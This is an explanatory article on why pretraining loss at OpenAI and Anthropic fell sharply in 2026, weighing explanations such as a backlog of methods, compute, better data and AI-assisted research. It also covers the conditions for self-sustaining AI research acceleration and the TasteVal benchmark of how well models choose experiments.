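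gw guesses that the model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining, either of which would have come five or six months after Spud. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time for at least one bigger run, or several overlapping ones.

Earlier reports that pretraining had stalled support the idea of a blockage. Most people blamed a shortage of good text, but Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) says the public evidence was also consistent with low returns to extra compute.

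A backlog of unused methods can also make loss fall steeply, even if research hasn't sped up. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider what would happen if companies agreed not to train models below a certain loss. Researchers would keep finding better methods, so a company that later dropped the limit could catch up very quickly, perhaps to nearly where it would have been without the limit. Two years of failed training runs would have much the same effect as two years under such a limit.

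gw doesn't claim to have proved any of this, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR should have included it. Its main weakness is that Brockman was describing his own company's new model, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many unused methods had built up. The flat years may also have a less dramatic cause. OpenAI could have used better methods to make its models cheaper instead of more accurate, which the chart would not show because it leaves out what each model cost to train.

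If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The loss fell from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 in September 2026, an average of 0.043 a year. A further fall to 0.69 would take about 20 months at that pace, but just over five months at the pace METR measured since February.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. METR thinks that the fall in Anthropic's loss also sped up in 2026, but less clearly than the fall in OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies tested on different text, so the curves don't show whose models predict better.

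This comparison favours gw's explanation. Anthropic's steadier curve suggests that the flat stretch in OpenAI's record is more unusual than the fall that ended it. If something available to the whole industry had caused the fall, such as better chips or better coding agents, we would expect a similar break at both companies. nostalgebraist found a similar pattern in capability scores, where each company sped up once, at its own time. But the backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have started falling faster.

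### Bigger computers, better text or AI researchers

A jump in compute may have contributed at both companies. A comment under *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicted that training compute would keep rising quickly until 2026, when sites drawing about a gigawatt each would be completed for individual AI companies, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas. This fits gw's account, which also includes a jump in compute. But compute alone would leave the old scaling law intact, so a plot of loss against training compute would show the new models on the same curve as the old ones. Raschka has asked for that plot. Kaplan credits most of Anthropic's recent gains to algorithms, which suggests that methods, rather than compute, explain the fall there.

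Better training text would also have lowered the loss. OpenAI could have collected more code, filtered it more carefully or had models write new examples. These changes should help most on text that resembles the new data, so the loss would have fallen less on, say, novels or legal documents.

The last explanation is that AI agents helped find better training methods. If so, the loss would fall faster and faster at every company with good agents, because agents should become more useful as models improve.

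| Explanation | What should happen or show up |
|---|---|
| Backlog of methods at OpenAI | The fall slows when the backlog is gone |
| Jump in compute | Old and new models lie on one curve of loss against compute |
| Better text | The fall is largest on text like the new training data |
| AI agents doing research | The fall keeps steepening and appears at other companies |

Agents are unlikely to have caused the break in February. A model released that month needed months of training, and researchers had to choose its methods before training began. Until June, OpenAI's researchers were using less than one agent-workday for each human workday. The burst of new training methods that Pachocki thinks possible would come in 2027 at the earliest. Agents could still have contributed to the later models, which account for much of the fall.

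### What the loss misses

Lorica points out that GPT-4o scored 127 on the ECI and o3 scored 149, at nearly the same loss. That gap is slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Someone with only the loss chart would have concluded that OpenAI made almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3.

Using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov estimates that about half of the improvement in open models is not reflected in their pretraining loss. In the fitted trend, a model scores 6.9 ECI points higher than one with the same loss released a year earlier, while the best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year in total.

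In 2026, by contrast, the loss fell much faster, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a matching acceleration. In a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that a model can improve either by predicting each token better or by making better use of the thousands of tokens in a long answer, and that OpenAI's models have shifted between the two over time. If OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from longer reasoning and its gains in 2026 came more from pretraining, overall capability could have risen steadily even though the loss fell unevenly.

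METR offers this only as a possible explanation. If it is correct, the sharp fall in loss would show that one source of progress had started working again, but it would not be evidence that OpenAI's models as a whole were improving seven times as fast.

The loss could also become less informative if companies agree to limit how low it can go, as Pachocki proposes. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model that never writes the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing one, however capable it was. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company could also change how it splits text into tokens or train on something other than predicting the next token. It might then be unclear whether the company was cheating.

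### When AI labour could outrun falling returns

In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham presented the paper behind the 15% threshold mentioned earlier. Cunningham and colleagues derived that threshold from a general condition for what they call a self-sustaining acceleration, one that needs no extra staff or chips:

returns to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

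The three terms describe a loop. More research effort makes training more efficient, more efficient training produces more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort. Each term measures how strongly one step affects the next, and each pass around the loop has a bigger effect than the last only if their product exceeds 1.

To illustrate with round numbers, suppose that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, so that returns are 1, and that doubling efficiency adds five points to a model's ECI score. After efficiency doubles, the next improvement takes twice as much effort to find, so progress slows to half its former pace unless research effort also doubles. If staff and chips are fixed, the five extra points must make research twice as productive to maintain the pace. Each point would then have to raise research productivity by about 15% (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01),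 which happens to match their threshold.

| Research gain per ECI point | Research effort after one doubling of efficiency | Pace of progress after it |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.54 times as much | 0.77 times as fast |
| 15% | 2.01 times as much | about the same |
| 20% | 2.49 times as much | 1.24 times as fast |

The first row uses their estimate for the period since coding agents appeared. In that case, agents make up for only part of the falling returns, so progress still slows unless the laboratory adds people or chips. In the last row, each doubling takes about four-fifths as long as the one before. If the first took a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into about five years, so in practice at least one of the three terms would have to weaken before then.

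The result is very sensitive to the returns to research, and the estimates listed earlier imply returns from 0.4 to 2.1. If each doubling of efficiency still adds five points, the threshold is 41% per point with returns of 0.4 and 7% with returns of 2.1. Agents would already meet the 7% threshold. But the 2.1 figure comes from a high estimate of how fast efficiency is growing. If efficiency doubles more often while scores rise no faster, each doubling must add fewer points, which raises the threshold above 7%.

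A real acceleration might also be short. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of training and leaves another untouched. If the two parts each use half the compute, making one ten times as efficient reduces the total by 45%, but making it a hundred times as efficient reduces the total by only 49.5%. A few months of rapidly falling loss could be such a spurt.

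Computing power for experiments may be another bottleneck, because agents that think of more ideas still need chips to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a released model.

To estimate the three terms properly, they ask companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, the split of research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. These figures would also help explain the fall in loss, which Cunningham also helped METR analyze. The training compute would show how far OpenAI had moved along the old curve just by using more compute, and the share of advances would show how much AI contributed.

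### Choosing the next experiment

If chips for experiments are scarce, it matters how well agents choose which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight new research problems, such as selecting pretraining text or fine-tuning a model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison.

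They also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent. Everyone had one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. A model that needed 20 hours to match a result that took the expert 40 would get a compute multiplier of 2.

The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

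The quality of the models' final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. The two findings are compatible because gains get smaller as a run goes on. If the expert's last 20 hours bring only a slight improvement, a model can match the expert's final result in half the time and still finish barely ahead.

The models' solutions also contained no fundamentally new components, according to another AI model that Jaffe and Sherburn used to classify 540 of the submitted solutions. It found none in the experts' solutions either, so the problems may not have required invention. The models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from chance. Those experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

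The test probably overstates how well the models would do on work at a leading laboratory. Each problem had a reliable score that took only minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although chance could have greatly affected a result from so few problems. They also gave everyone the problem to solve, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

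Since December 2025 the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points, or risen about 16% per point (range 8% to 25%). This can't be compared directly with the 15% threshold, because the threshold covers all research effort and the multiplier covers only the use of chips for experiments. Applying Greenblatt's weight of 0.45 for computing power reduces the 16% to about 7%. Faster coding would add to that, but a model adds nothing by choosing experiments if it chooses them worse than the staff do.

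The best models have only recently passed that point. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a multiplier of 0.14 on four of the problems, so an expert could have matched its results with about a seventh of the compute. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply only a few months later, when agents could already speed up coding but researchers still had good reason to choose the experiments themselves.
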